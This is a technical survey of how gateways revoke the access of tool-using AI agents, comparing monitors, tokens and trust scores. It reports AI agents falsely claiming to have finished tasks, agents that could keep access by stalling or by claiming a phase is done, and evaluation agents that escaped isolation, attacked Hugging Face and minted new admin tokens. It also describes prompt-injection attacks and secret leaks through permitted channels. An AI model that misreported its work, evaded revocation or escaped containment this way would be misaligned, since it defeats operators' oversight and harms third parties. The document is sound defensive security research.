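In the timeline of the cancelled session, the developer pressed stop three minutes after the tester read the attacker's instructions. The remaining steps took 32 seconds. The length of the exposure window therefore depends mostly on the trigger, the event that starts a revocation.

### Choosing a trigger

| Trigger | Source a gateway can trust | Main weakness |
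|---|---|---|
| Session end | The software that runs the agent | Temporary access lasts as long as the session |
| Completion of a subtask | A test the monitor runs, or a workflow step | Somebody has to define completion in advance |
| Expiry | A clock at the gateway | The clock doesn't follow the work |
| Human order | An authenticated control outside the agent | People notice late, or not at all |
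| Detected misbehaviour | A monitor outside the model | False alarms and missed attacks |

Session end is the easiest trigger to get right, since the software that runs the agent can detect when the run stops. But a session may last for hours, and an agent that needed a file for one step would keep access to it until the end. Revoking access after each subtask avoids this but requires more planning. Access that expires after a set time ends without anyone having to detect that the work is done, even if a revocation message gets lost. However, it may expire before slow work is finished if the limit is short, or stay open after fast work is done if the limit is long.

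A gateway can combine triggers and revoke access when the first one occurs. For example, the tester could keep access to some private test data until the tests pass, the session ends, 30 minutes go by or the developer objects.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) adds triggers for revocation that undermine the reason for a grant, such as a leaked credential, a poisoned memory or a change of model or prompt. Changes to an agent's tools can also justify revocation, because an operator's approval for an agent to read a calendar doesn't cover what the agent can do once it also has a tool for sending email.

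### When a person says stop

Software can fail to carry out a human order. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested six agent frameworks, the libraries that developers use to build agents, with small scripted workflows and no model. Five of them can pause for human approval before a sensitive action, but all five let other actions from the same step run during the pause. For example, if a model asks to issue a refund, which needs approval, and to email the customer in the same step, the framework holds the refund but sends the email while the person is still deciding. Rejecting the plan can't stop the email.

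When live models drove the frameworks, 215 of 1,200 runs leaked an action in this way. On a more natural set of customer-service tasks, the models made their changes one at a time and the fault did not appear, though injected instructions could trigger it.

All six frameworks also let some tools take effect after the caller had seen the run cancelled. Three frameworks let an action finish after the caller had received a timeout, while OpenAI's Agents SDK does not allow its timeout to be attached to a tool it can't interrupt. This suggests framework designers can avoid at least some of these faults.

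Khan's remedy is SoundGate, a separate program that every effect must pass through. It blocked all the measured faults, provided no effect bypassed it. A membrane gateway sits in the same place, so the developer's stop button should change the session's epoch at the gateway as well as cancel the run in the framework.

### Why an agent can't announce its own completion

The agent's own report would be the simplest way to detect the end of a subtask, but evidence suggests that such reports are unreliable. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on five review tasks, such as auditing the code of a billing service. All the files fitted in each model's context window. The test was lenient because it counted a file as covered if the agent saw a single line that appeared nowhere else.

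The agents still missed at least one file in 67.9% of the 1,140 runs. In 409 of those 774 incomplete reviews, the agent claimed the review was complete, and in another 213 it didn't mention the gap, so 80.4% were misleading. A language model classified the final replies, while the transcripts showed which files the agents had read. Requiring six of the models to use sub-agents improved coverage, but most of the incomplete reviews were still misleading. A coordinator's statement that the tester has finished is therefore no safer to rely on than the tester's own.

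A structured status field doesn't solve the problem either. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, examined agents that write "success" or "fail" to a database when they stop. Agents using older models such as GPT-4o wrote "success" in 1,425 (75.8%) of the 1,879 failed runs where they recorded a status. In customer service tests, agents using newer models falsely claimed success in 45% of failures on airline tasks and 47% on retail tasks, but only 3% on telecom tasks, where a simulated user could check the result. Advani cautions that other differences between the domains may explain part of that gap.

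Honest mistakes of this kind would mostly make a gateway revoke access too early. An agent under an attacker's influence could instead keep its access by never reporting that it has finished. If completing one phase opens the permissions for the next, the agent could also falsely claim completion, for example by declaring the tests finished to get deployment access. A gateway can safely let an agent give up a handle early, since that only reduces the agent's authority, but it needs an independent trigger for agents that don't give up their handles.

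### How PORTICO ends access after a subtask

PORTICO, the monitor that Santos-Grueiro built for coding agents, takes its triggers from outside the model. Somebody first writes a task contract, which PORTICO compiles into four parts: the initial permissions, rules for granting more, rules for closing those grants, and prohibitions that always apply. In shortened form, the contract for the timeout task looks like this:

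```
allowed from the start:
    src/api.py               read, write
    tests/test_api.py        read, write
available on request, while inspecting, patching or testing:
    src/serialization.py         read, write
    tests/test_serialization.py  read
    until: tests pass, subgoal complete, or phase exit
forbidden:
    notes/packaging.md       read
    requirements.txt         write
    every network host
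```

The agent's request for `src/serialization.py` doesn't read or change the file. PORTICO checks the request against the contract and the current phase, and treats any reason the agent gives as advice at most. If a rule matches, PORTICO opens a grant and creates opaque handles, such as `g0001:r1`, that appear among the agent's options on its next turn. Each handle covers one effect on one resource in one epoch, so the agent can't use a handle for reading the file to write to it.

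For each call, a catalog of tools translates the request into the resource and effect involved. PORTICO permits the call only if all of these hold:

```
no prohibition applies
the current phase allows the action
the call uses an initial permission or a handle from an open grant
```

Before it decides on any request, PORTICO processes all the closing events that have arrived. For example, if the agent edits the serialization file and the tests pass, PORTICO closes the grant, removes the grant's handles from the agent's options, and rejects them if the agent sends them again. The agent still remembers the file's name but can't use it to access the file.

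PORTICO closes a grant only in response to a trusted event, which can be the result of a test it launched, a phase change reported by the workflow software, or an authenticated human decision. If the model writes "subgoal complete", PORTICO records the statement but does not act on it. Reopening a closed grant also requires a new trusted event, such as human approval.

The agent still has some influence over the test trigger because it writes the code being tested. An agent that wanted to keep its access could leave the code broken so that the tests never pass. The contract's phase limit matters in that case, and adding an expiry time would be sensible.

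### What the PORTICO tests found

To isolate revocation, Santos-Grueiro built a second version that gave the same grants at the same moments but never closed them.

| Measure | PORTICO | Same grants without revocation |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed in the closure test | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Later rereads allowed through an old handle | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Forbidden writes through an old handle | 0 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
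| Supplementary repository tasks completed | 31 of 42 | 42 of 42 |

In the write test, a fixed script obtained a handle, used it once legitimately, and tried a forbidden write after the grant had closed. Further tests replaced the file writes with a mix of file changes, version control changes and network requests. Six used a scripted agent, and six used a live model, Qwen3-Coder 30B, told to reuse the old handle. Both sets gave the same result, 0 of 6 against 6 of 6.

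A refused call could also mean that the tool was broken, and *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt* says tests of revocation must rule this out. Here, all six legitimate uses worked in both sets before the grants closed, so the tools were working.

PORTICO also hides closed handles from the model, but the tests give less reason to copy that feature. A version that showed the model many more options but applied the same checks to every call also stopped every forbidden effect. It blocked more forbidden attempts than PORTICO in four tasks (84 compared with 67) and fewer in another eight (39 compared with 48). For a gateway, checking each call at the moment of use is more important than hiding closed handles.

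#### The cost in completed work

PORTICO completed 161 of 185 runs on bounded coding tasks (87%), while a static allowlist, which gives the same access throughout, completed 180 (97%). A version of PORTICO that couldn't grant anything beyond the initial permissions completed only 21%, so most of PORTICO's completed runs depended on additional permissions.

The gap of 19 runs overstates the loss of legitimate work. The allowlist stayed within the contract in about 92% of its runs (170 or 171), so between 165 and 171 runs must have both finished and stayed within the contract. PORTICO finished 161 runs and never left the contract.

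This comparison also mixes revocation with PORTICO's narrower permissions. The supplementary repository tests better isolate how revocation affects task completion. They covered 42 cases, combining contracts for real Python projects with different models and setups. PORTICO completed 31 (74%), while the version that kept its grants open completed all 42. Some contracts closed access too early or offered no trusted way to reopen it, and some models didn't request a new grant. An operator could recover some of this work by splitting a long subtask in two or by letting a person approve a renewal. Making access permanent would also recover it, but agents would then keep access they no longer need.

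#### How far the results reach

The samples are small. A system that failed a quarter of the time would still pass ten independent tests in a row about once in 18 attempts. The PORTICO runs aren't independent, since repeats used the same tasks at the model's least random setting. However, refusing a closed handle is a fixed rule in the code, so these tests mainly confirm that the code follows it and don't estimate how often agents would misuse old access. The main tests on real repositories can't show a safety benefit, because all six conditions, including full access, completed 14 of 14 contracts without a forbidden effect. The harness also handled requests one at a time, so it never tested closing a handle while a call was running.

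PORTICO depends most heavily on its contracts. In most of the tests, the same contract determined both what PORTICO blocked and what the scorer counted as a violation, so a mistake in the contract could go undetected. The tests of old handles were scored using separate answer files that PORTICO never read. When Santos-Grueiro deliberately added the wrong file to a contract's grant rules, PORTICO allowed the violation. Removing the right rule made it block legitimate work. Eight templates reproduced the structure of 35 out of 36 contracts held back for testing, which suggests that operators could reuse parts of contracts, but nobody measured how long contracts take to write or whether two authors would agree on them.

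### AgentCap's policy checks and trust score

AgentCap reacts to suspicious behaviour as well as to the progress of a task. Before an agent can use a tool, a policy engine checks seven conditions:

- The agent isn't in a sandbox after earlier trouble.
- The tool is in the catalog.
- Sensitive arguments have an acceptable source.
- The policy allows the purpose that the agent declares.
- The agent's trust score is high enough.
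- The agent already holds any permissions that this one requires.
- The new permission wouldn't complete a forbidden combination.

If all seven hold, the engine signs the agent's short-lived token, which also records the declared purpose. In the banking example from Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, the 30-second token for sending money allows one call and requires a trust score of at least 0.8.

The trust score runs from 0 to 1 and starts at 0.8. A refused request counts as an anomaly, as does a completed call that the surrounding software labels anomalous. With the default settings, the score *t* changes like this:

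```
normal outcome:  new t = t + 0.01 × (1 − t)
anomaly:         new t = t × 0.7

first anomaly:   0.800 × 0.7 = 0.560
second anomaly:  0.560 × 0.7 = 0.392
third anomaly:   0.392 × 0.7 = 0.274
```

The agent loses write access after the second anomaly. After the third, AgentCap revokes everything and puts the agent in a sandbox. The payment rule is stricter, because the agent needs 0.8 for a new payment token and already falls short at 0.560.

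Recovery is much slower. Each normal outcome shrinks the distance between the score and 1 by 1%. To climb from 0.560 to 0.8, that distance has to fall from 0.44 to 0.20:

```
0.44 × 0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.20
n ≥ ln(0.20 / 0.44) / ln(0.99) ≈ 78.5
```

The agent therefore needs 79 normal outcomes in a row to make up for one anomaly. If each new sub-agent starts with a score of 0.8, a coordinator could avoid the wait by launching another one, so a gateway should not give a sub-agent a higher score than its parent has.

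#### Blocking attacks is separate from revoking access

Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tested AgentCap on AgentDojo and InjecAgent, two benchmarks that hide an attacker's instructions in the content an agent reads. AgentDojo has 949 attacked cases in areas such as banking and travel, and InjecAgent has 1,054.

| Benchmark and model | Successful attacks, without and with AgentCap | User tasks completed under attack, without and with AgentCap |
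|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.63%, 5.09% | 73.61%, 74.88% |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.23%, 0.00% | 75.68%, 75.04% |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.24%, 8.63% | 74.10%, 62.24% |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 11.95%, 0.00% | 72.96%, 65.37% |

When there was no attack, AgentCap lowered task completion by 3.1 to 11.7 percentage points, depending on the model and benchmark. Each figure comes from a single run over all the tasks, so it's unclear how much the results would vary between runs. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao wrote the policies from the tool and task descriptions and finalized them before the tests. Writing policies would be harder for an operator whose agents face less predictable tasks.

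These are good results for deciding which calls to allow. A typical blocked attack puts a payment instruction in a transaction record. AgentCap refuses the payment because the recipient's name appears only in untrusted content. The attacker never gets a token, so there is nothing to revoke. The benchmarks don't include a version of AgentCap with revocation turned off and, unlike PORTICO's closure tests, they don't test old tokens.

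The direct evidence about revocation consists of software tests and trials of 23 trust settings. Agents were sandboxed after one to ten anomalies, depending on the setting, but these numbers can be calculated from the formula. For example, if the score starts at 0.8 and decays by 10% per anomaly, the tenth anomaly brings it to 0.8 × 0.9¹⁰ = 0.279, just below the limit of 0.3. AgentCap also allowed the legitimate request included in each trial. The trials don't show what happens to a well-behaved agent that is wrongly flagged for anomalies repeatedly over a long session.

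### False alarms, missed attacks and partial responses

Even a good monitor can produce mostly false alarms, because misbehaviour is rare. For example, if 10 calls in 10,000 are malicious, a monitor that catches 90% of malicious calls and wrongly flags 1% of ordinary ones would raise 9 correct alarms and about 100 false ones. Under AgentCap's default settings, an agent with that false-alarm rate would have a 45% chance of completing the 79 normal outcomes it needs before the next false alarm. Refusals also reduce trust, so an honest agent loses trust when it calls tools in the wrong order.

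Incomplete records cause some false alarms. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), a study of 20,574 sessions, lists ways a reader of the chat log can wrongly infer misbehaviour. The most common, at 35.68%, is concluding that the agent didn't do something it may have done through tool calls or file edits outside the log. A gateway's own record of calls would prevent some of these errors.

Monitors also miss things. Advani asked five language models to judge whether agents had completed their tasks. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation of real from false successes, no combination of model and prompt scored above 0.65 on the customer-service tasks. The judges tended to rate a task as complete when the agent's closing message was confident. Simple classifiers trained on examples scored 0.83. False claims of success may be easier or harder to detect than attacks,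 but these results are a reason not to let one model's judgment decide whether to revoke access. AgentCap can also miss harmful calls. If a harmful call passes its policy and no other software flags it, AgentCap counts the call as a normal outcome and raises the agent's score.

With alarms this uncertain, the first response should be easy to reverse. *Authorization Architectures* distinguishes a suspended agent from a retired one and keeps the records of both. If a monitor flags the tester's strange commits, the gateway could suspend the tester's ability to commit and start tests but still let it read the branch. The developer can then review the evidence. If the alarm was false, the tester has lost some time but no work. If it was right, the gateway revokes everything below the tester's handle.

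If the gateway removes write access first, the agent can still leak what it can read, so "write access" should include anything that sends data out, such as email, web requests and messages to other agents. The gateway should hold an irreversible action, such as a payment, at the first alarm rather than waiting for a second. Suspension has to be a separate state because epochs never go backwards. If the gateway has already revoked a handle because of a false alarm, it should issue a new one.

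### Detection delay in the Hugging Face attack

In the best-documented field case, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, in July 2026. The agents were supposed to be working in isolation on security evaluations, but they had found a way out through Artifactory, a store of software packages on OpenAI's own network. The dates below come from OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* and, for the earliest events, from Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), which is based on an OpenAI talk.

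| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents first reach the internet through Artifactory |
| 4 July | Their activity causes an outage, and OpenAI revokes the compromised credentials |
| 8 July | Agents find a new way to exchange messages through Artifactory |
| 9–13 July | Agents store credentials and attack files for Hugging Face in an outside account |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that somebody has attacked it |
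| 19 July | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to unusual calls |
| 20 July | OpenAI links its agents to the attack and begins cutting off access |
| 23 July | OpenAI reports all work using that family of models shut down |
| 29 July | OpenAI finds and shuts down one more version |

The alert that started the main response came ten days after the agents began preparing files for the attack. Shutting down the known work took four more days, and the last version ran for another six. Detection was thus the longest single delay. According to Willison, the agents took less than 13 hours to go from running code in one part of Hugging Face's systems to controlling several clusters of machines. Because the attack ended before anyone ordered revocation, a faster revocation command would have made little difference.

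An outage, rather than a misbehaviour monitor, led OpenAI to revoke credentials and repair the flaw on 4 July, but the agents were communicating again four days later. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company conceded some early signals could have prompted an earlier response. On 19 July, agents in a separate evaluation found key material left over from earlier activity and used it to make a new administrator token. Revoking tokens achieves little while an agent can make more, so when a trigger points to a stolen signing key, the operator has to replace the key.

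This is one incident in a research environment that ran models with reduced safeguards, and it doesn't measure how a membrane would have performed. But it suggests that abuse reports from tool operators could be another trigger. Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI, which was running the agents. When OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 20 July about stolen credentials, Hugging Face had already replaced two of them. A gateway should therefore give the operators of its tool servers an authenticated way to report abuse, and suspend the session concerned as soon as a report arrives.

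## What must be trusted for revocation to hold?

A trigger only starts a revocation. Whether the agents then lose access depends on the trusted computing base, which is every component whose failure would break the guarantee. The agents' models are not part of it, because the gateway must cut off the tester even if the tester is fully following an attacker's instructions.

### The trusted computing base

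| Component | Example of an error or compromise | What can continue after revocation |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway code | A fault in the epoch check makes the gateway forward the call | Every call that triggers the fault |
| Handle table | An operator restores a backup that sets the session back to epoch 7 | Use of every handle in the backup |
| Credential store | Someone copies the repository's access token | Direct calls to the repository until the token stops working there |
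| Tool schemas and rules | The rule for `start_tests` treats the real task ID as plain data | Use of the job by any route that accepts the ID |
| Policy author | The policy leaves `deploy.release` out of the session's epoch check | Deployments |
| Tool servers | An attacker controls the repository server | Anything the server can do with its own objects and stored tokens |
| Network isolation | A firewall rule lets the tester reach the repository server directly | Any call for which the tester can find a credential |

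Some failures are safe, such as when the handle table loses a row and the gateway refuses the call because it finds no match. The dangerous failures let calls through, and a small coding mistake can cause one. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) describes ScopeGate, a program that checks agents' tool calls before they run. An early version refused a payment only if the amount was greater than a limit. It let through an amount of NaN, a special value meaning "not a number", because NaN is never greater than any limit. The corrected version allows a payment only if the amount is a finite number between zero and the limit.

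An epoch check should follow the same pattern by requiring the handle's epoch to equal the session's. This check would refuse a damaged row with NaN in the epoch column, but a gateway that only refuses handles with a lower epoch than the session's could accept it.

Tool servers are harder to check because outside vendors usually run them. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (Errico, Ngiam and Sojan, 2025), whose authors all work for technology vendors, lists several incidents. In one, an unofficial server for the email service Postmark secretly copied every outgoing message to attackers. A gateway in front of it would have forwarded ordinary `mail.send` calls with no sign of the copying. Revoking a session would have stopped that session's next email, but the attackers would have kept the earlier ones and gone on copying mail from other sessions.

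A malicious server can also attack the software that connects to it. Errico and colleagues cite a flaw in `mcp-remote`, a package with more than 437,000 downloads, that let a malicious server run code on the connecting machine. If a gateway had a similar flaw, one malicious server could take over the handle table and every stored credential. An operator can limit the damage by handling each vendor's messages in a separate process that has only that vendor's credential.

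### Errors in the policy

A gateway that works perfectly will still enforce a bad policy. In DelegateGuard, a trusted component called the adapter turns the user's task into the first grant, which limits every later grant. Tran-Truong and colleagues left the monitor unchanged, introduced errors into the adapter's output, and replayed 45 attacks and 45 legitimate actions under each configuration.

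| Adapter's output | Attacks that succeeded | Legitimate actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Only what the task needs | 0 of 45 | 0 of 45 |
| One unneeded external destination | 30 of 45 | 0 of 45 |
| The same destination, with data labels missing | 30 of 45 | 0 of 45 |
| Purpose too broad, mismatched label, or no permission to transmit (tested separately) | 0 of 45 | 45 of 45 |
| Five other errors, such as an unused operation (tested separately) | 0 of 45 | 0 of 45 |

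Revocation held despite the bad policy, because the monitor found a revoked ancestor and blocked all 15 attacks that tried to use revoked authority. But the other 30 attacks didn't need revoked authority. They sent data to the extra destination or passed on access to it while the session was active, and a later revocation can't bring that data back.

The error that let attacks through blocked no legitimate work. Users will complain within minutes if a policy stops them from sending anything, but nobody has a reason to report an allowed destination that the task never uses. Tran-Truong and colleagues therefore want a person or an organizational rule to confirm each new external destination, and unlabeled data to stay inside by default. The five errors that were harmless in these workflows may not be harmless in others.

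It also matters who writes the policy. Mellafe Zuvic argues that no part of it may come from a model's output, even indirectly or while the system is offline, because an attacker who can influence the model could then influence the rules that restrict it. This would rule out asking a language model to draft the rules for each tool, which an operator with hundreds of tools will probably want to do. Such drafts are risky because they would rely on the vendor's tool descriptions, and a malicious vendor can hide instructions in them. If an operator does use drafts, a person should compare every handle and destination with the tool's actual behaviour before the rules take effect.

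### Values that handles don't cover

Mellafe Zuvic examined the public code of LangChain, LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which developers use to build agents. All of them can limit which tools an agent may call. The paper calls this capability gating, though it uses "capability" to mean an available tool, not an unforgeable reference. But by default, none of them checks whether the values in a particular call are authorized.

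In the paper's demonstration, an agent under an attacker's influence calls a tool to change a shop's payout account to the attacker's. The call is correctly formatted, and LangChain's normal process carries it out against a mock payment system. ScopeGate refuses the same call because the account isn't on the operator's list.

This is the confused deputy problem again. The software uses the shop's authority on an account that the attacker named. Revoking the session afterwards would leave the new account in the payment system, where it would continue to receive money.

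A membrane gateway prevents part of this. If the tool accepts an account only as a handle, the attacker's account number has no row in the handle table and the call fails. But amounts, email addresses and the text of a commit are plain data, so the table doesn't restrict them. The gateway needs separate rules for those values, such as spending limits and lists of approved recipients.

ScopeGate refused all 48 prepared attempts to get around it. An attacker model that was given the reason for each refusal then made 29 unauthorized attempts in 40 rounds, and ScopeGate refused those too. Mellafe Zuvic wrote both ScopeGate and the prepared attempts, and doesn't claim that the results rule out every bypass.

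A companion test suggests why operators shouldn't leave these decisions to the model. The average rate of attempted unauthorized calls was 60.3% across 12 cheaper models and 18.9% across 15 flagship models. An operator may well choose a cheap model for a routine sub-agent like the tester.

### Complete mediation

Complete mediation means that every use of a resource goes through the check. A membrane has no effect on a connection that never reaches the gateway. If the tester has a shell, open network access and a repository password from an old configuration file, it can keep committing regardless of the epoch.

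The tester doesn't need bad intentions to do this. Errico and colleagues point out that developers want agents to try another approach when something fails, and that an agent may keep attempting a blocked operation by a different path. The agent sees a revocation as just another error. The other path may not need a password. Researchers at the security company Knostic found more than 1,800 MCP servers on the public internet with no authentication. OpenAI reported after the Hugging Face attack that even a test environment meant to be isolated can leave a way out.

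How much a gateway covers depends on where it sits. Michalak (2026), in *Agent Route Origin Authorization (AgentROA)*, compares four positions:

| Position of the gateway | What it covers | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| In front of MCP servers | Calls to those servers | Shell commands, direct library calls and other protocols |
| Between an organization's services | Calls from one service to another, in any protocol | Anything that doesn't cross between services |
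| At the network exit | All outbound calls | Operations that make no outbound call |
| In front of one sensitive system | Agents' requests to that system | Requests to every other system |

An MCP proxy can wrap handles but leaves many other routes open. A gateway at the network exit covers far more routes, but it can't easily tell a commit from a read when traffic is encrypted. The two work well together if the gateway blocks every connection from the agents' machines except the one to the proxy. Tran-Truong and colleagues also say their monitor needs a network policy to stop agents from opening their own connections.

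An operator can also block these routes at the service itself. If the repository server accepts requests only from the gateway, the tester cannot use a password found in an old file to connect directly. This is practical for services the operator runs, but an outside vendor may not offer such a setting.

### A secret in a permitted message

Closing every other route still leaves the permitted ones. Suppose the tester may post review comments on a public repository, and it has read a private signing key in the job's log. A monitor like DelegateGuard compares these facts with the grant:

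| | Ordinary comment | Leak |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | Tester | Tester |
| Purpose | Report test results | Report test results |
| Declared data label | Test results | Test results |
| Operation | Post | Post |
| Destination | Public review | Public review |
| Every ancestor active | Yes | Yes |
| Text, which the monitor ignores | "All tests passed" | "All tests passed", then the key |

The monitor's decision depends only on the first six rows. These rows are identical for the two comments, so if the monitor permits the ordinary comment, it must also permit the leak. Tran-Truong and colleagues prove more generally (Proposition 1) that if a monitor ignores the content and amount of data, an agent can send any secret to a permitted destination that outsiders can see.

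Tests of DelegateGuard showed the same limit. Three of 26 attacks got past it, all through public review comments. Most of the 26 stayed within the agent's permissions. In longer runs with a live model, 9 of 45 attacked workflows leaked the secret through such comments, compared with 38 of 45 without DelegateGuard. When the researchers added three more workflows with public destinations, 36 of 84 attacks succeeded. No attacks succeeded when they treated every permitted destination as private.

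A membrane has the same weakness because it lets plain data through. After revocation, the tester can't post another comment, but the signing key is already public. Anyone who copied it can sign a false release without the session's handles, so the operator must also replace the key.

Stopping the leak requires checking the text itself. Filtering every message would block too much legitimate work, as it did in Tran-Truong and colleagues' tests. It makes more sense to filter only messages on channels that outsiders can read, or to hold those messages until a person approves them.

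### Tokens that each service checks

In the designs described so far, one gateway makes every decision. Another approach gives each agent a signed token that it presents directly to the service. *Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz et al., 2014) proposed such a token for cloud services. A macaroon carries a list of conditions, and anyone who holds it can add conditions but can't remove them.

The construction uses an HMAC, a short code computed from a message and a secret key. Nobody can compute the code without the key or work backwards from the code to the key. Each condition's code becomes the key for the next:

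```
s0 = HMAC(root key, "macaroon 4471")
s1 = HMAC(s0, "the gateway confirms that the session is active")
s2 = HMAC(s1, "branch = fix-timeout")
s3 = HMAC(s2, "operation = commit")
```

The repository server creates the root key and gives `s0` to the gateway. The gateway adds the next two conditions and gives the coordinator `s2`. The coordinator adds the last condition, which allows the tester only to commit, and passes on the list of conditions with `s3`. The tester can't remove that condition, because that would require `s2`. When the tester presents the macaroon, the server recomputes the chain from its root key, compares the result with `s3` and checks every condition.

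The coordinator narrowed the tester's authority without contacting the gateway or the repository server, but revoking authority is harder. Without the gateway's condition, the server would have to keep a list of cancelled macaroons or change the root key, and changing the key would cancel every macaroon made from it.

The gateway's condition avoids this by requiring the tester to attach a recent confirmation from the gateway to each request. If each confirmation lasts ten seconds and the developer cancels at 10:25:00, the gateway stops issuing confirmations and the tester's access ends by 10:25:10.

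That limit also means every macaroon stops working within ten seconds if the gateway goes down. If confirmations lasted an hour, the agents could keep working through most outages, but a cancelled agent could also continue for up to an hour. Any design that lets a service act on old information has this trade-off.

### Checks at both the gateway and the service

In the AgentROA draft, a gateway checks a signed envelope that lists what the session may do, then signs a receipt for its decision before forwarding the call. Under the strictest arrangement, a sensitive service refuses any agent's request that lacks a valid receipt. The receipt includes a hash of the call's arguments, so an agent can't use a receipt for one payment to make a different one.

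Requiring receipts signed by the gateway helps when an agent gets around the gateway. If the tester finds a password for the deployment service, it can't use the password without a receipt. The requirement helps much less if an attacker takes over the gateway, because the attacker can sign receipts with the gateway's key. The service can't repeat the gateway's check from the receipt either, since the receipt contains only a hash of the delegation chain. For revocation to hold when the gateway is compromised, the service needs its own record of revoked sessions, from a source that the gateway doesn't control.

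AgentROA was one person's proposal and never became a standard. Michalak's draft expired in October 2026, and an IETF (2026) record shows that his company, Nivalto, filed a patent disclosure about it. The draft recommends explicit revocation but does not require it. It also requires the gateway to reject a repeated pair of envelope and session identifiers, a rule that seems to need correction. An agent presents the same envelope throughout its session, so the rule, taken literally, would block the agent's second call.

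*Governed Action Protocol (GAP)* (Shovan, 2026) is a broader proposal that covers medical devices and industrial equipment as well as agents. It is also an individual Internet-Draft, dated 30 June 2026 and due to expire on 1 January 2027. GAP requires the gateway to check the whole delegation chain on every call. If a client repeats a request, the gateway may return its stored answer only after confirming that nobody has revoked the grant since.

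GAP's equipment may lose contact with the gateway, so a device can carry a signed list of revoked grants. Shovan recommends a maximum age of 24 hours for lists covering the most tightly controlled class of capabilities and seven days for the other classes. A revocation made just after a device receives its list could take up to a day or a week to reach it. That delay may be acceptable for a device that would be dangerous to switch off, but it is far too long for a coding agent with a reliable network connection.

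| | One central gateway | Tokens checked by each service | Gateway and service both check |
|---|---|---|---|
| When revocation takes effect | When every copy of the gateway has the new epoch | When the token or its last confirmation expires | When either one starts refusing |
| Agent gets around the gateway with a stolen password | The call succeeds | The call succeeds if the service still accepts passwords | The service refuses the call |
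| Attacker controls the gateway | Can use every stored credential | Can keep issuing confirmations | Can sign receipts, unless the service has its own revocation record |
| Gateway is down | Calls stop | Calls continue until confirmations expire | Calls stop |
| Changes to the tool servers | None | Every server must check the tokens | Every protected server must check receipts |

The central gateway is the only one of these that most operators can install today, because they can't change their vendors' servers. They can add checks to the services they run themselves, starting with deployment and payments, where a bypass would do the most harm.

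### Compromise and operator power

A central gateway can end a session in seconds because it holds all the credentials. An attacker who controls it can therefore act on every connected server, restore revoked sessions and alter the records of what happened. The operator can't rely on a compromised gateway to revoke its own access, so they need a separate way to cancel its tokens at each authorization server, and they should test it before it is needed. They should also send copies of the gateway's records to a system that the gateway can't edit.

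Less dramatic faults can also break the separation between sessions. Errico and colleagues report that a bug in Asana's MCP software exposed data to other customers. A similar bug in a shared gateway could let one session use another's rows, so an agent that had just lost its own access could use another session's.

Even when nothing is broken, whoever administers the gateway can read the agents' traffic, act under their authority or cut off a team's work. Requiring several people to approve a revocation would limit this power, but it would delay urgent revocations. GAP handles this with a temporary block that takes effect immediately and lasts 72 hours by default. Making the block permanent requires several approvals, none of which can come from the person who requested it.

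GAP can be configured to lift a block that doesn't get enough approvals in time, except for capabilities that affect physical safety. An agent session should never regain access that way, because nobody has decided that the danger is over. A sensible rule for a tool gateway is to let any one authorized person stop a session but require two to expand its authority.

### Failing open or closed

When a copy of the gateway can't reach the record of current epochs, it can fail open, continuing with the last epoch it received, or fail closed and refuse every call. Failing open keeps legitimate agents working, but a revoked agent keeps working too. It also gives an attacker a reason to cause the outage, for example by the kind of flooding Stefan and Mitchell warned about.

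Failing closed removes that reward, but it lets anyone who can overload the gateway stop every agent. Failing closed also doesn't stop the test job, and the cleanup process can't cancel the job if its calls go through the failed gateway. Cleanup therefore needs a separate route, and long jobs need leases.

The choice doesn't have to be the same for every tool. AgentROA lets a gateway continue with stored information during an outage if it marks its receipts as "degraded", and each service can decide whether to accept them. A documentation server could accept a degraded receipt for a few minutes, while the deployment service could refuse it immediately. Shovan also provides for emergency tokens, signed in advance, that work when the gateway is unreachable. The recommended lifetime is four hours, and the device has to report each use once it reconnects. Such a token may be justified for a nurse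 operating an infusion pump, but an agent shouldn't hold one, because the agent could then act when nobody could revoke its access.

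## What does a membrane gateway cost?

A membrane gateway takes time to check each call's authority, adds a network hop between the agent and its tools, rewrites results, stores handles, and changes how many tokens the model reads and writes. The check is the cheapest of these in most designs, and also the part that researchers measure most often. (Work that agents fail to finish, as in PORTICO's tests, is a separate cost.)

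### Checking authority

Tran-Truong and colleagues report a median of about 1–2 microseconds (millionths of a second) for DelegateGuard's check over 20,000 repetitions. They say this figure covers a set-membership test, not end-to-end time. For AgentCap, Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao report medians over 10,000 iterations of 66.9 microseconds to issue a token, 79.9 to verify one and 151.4 for a three-level delegation chain.

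DelegateGuard compares entries in a table, while AgentCap creates and verifies digital signatures, which takes much more computation, so these figures don't show that DelegateGuard is the better-written program. AgentCap's test for forbidden combinations of permissions, which involves no signatures, takes 0.6 microseconds.

The range can be just as wide within one gateway. *Governed MCP* (2026) describes a gateway that runs in an operating-system kernel and passes each call through six layers. Checking whether the agent's trust tier is high enough takes 1.15 microseconds. A model-based check of what the call means takes 358 milliseconds, about 300,000 times as long. Either number could appear in a comparison as the time per check.

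Like DelegateGuard's test, an epoch check looks up a few rows and compares numbers. It should therefore take microseconds if the gateway has the session's current epoch in its own memory.

### The extra hop

Uppala (2026), in *Prompts Don't Protect*, tested an MCP proxy that hides any tool an agent's role doesn't allow. The study's main concern was security. In 200 adversarial tasks, three models chose a forbidden tool 48.5% to 68.5% of the time when they could see it, and 4% to 37% of the time when the prompt listed the permitted tools and prohibited the rest. The proxy reduced this to zero by removing the forbidden tools from the list. (The models were fairly small, and the test forced them to choose a tool.)

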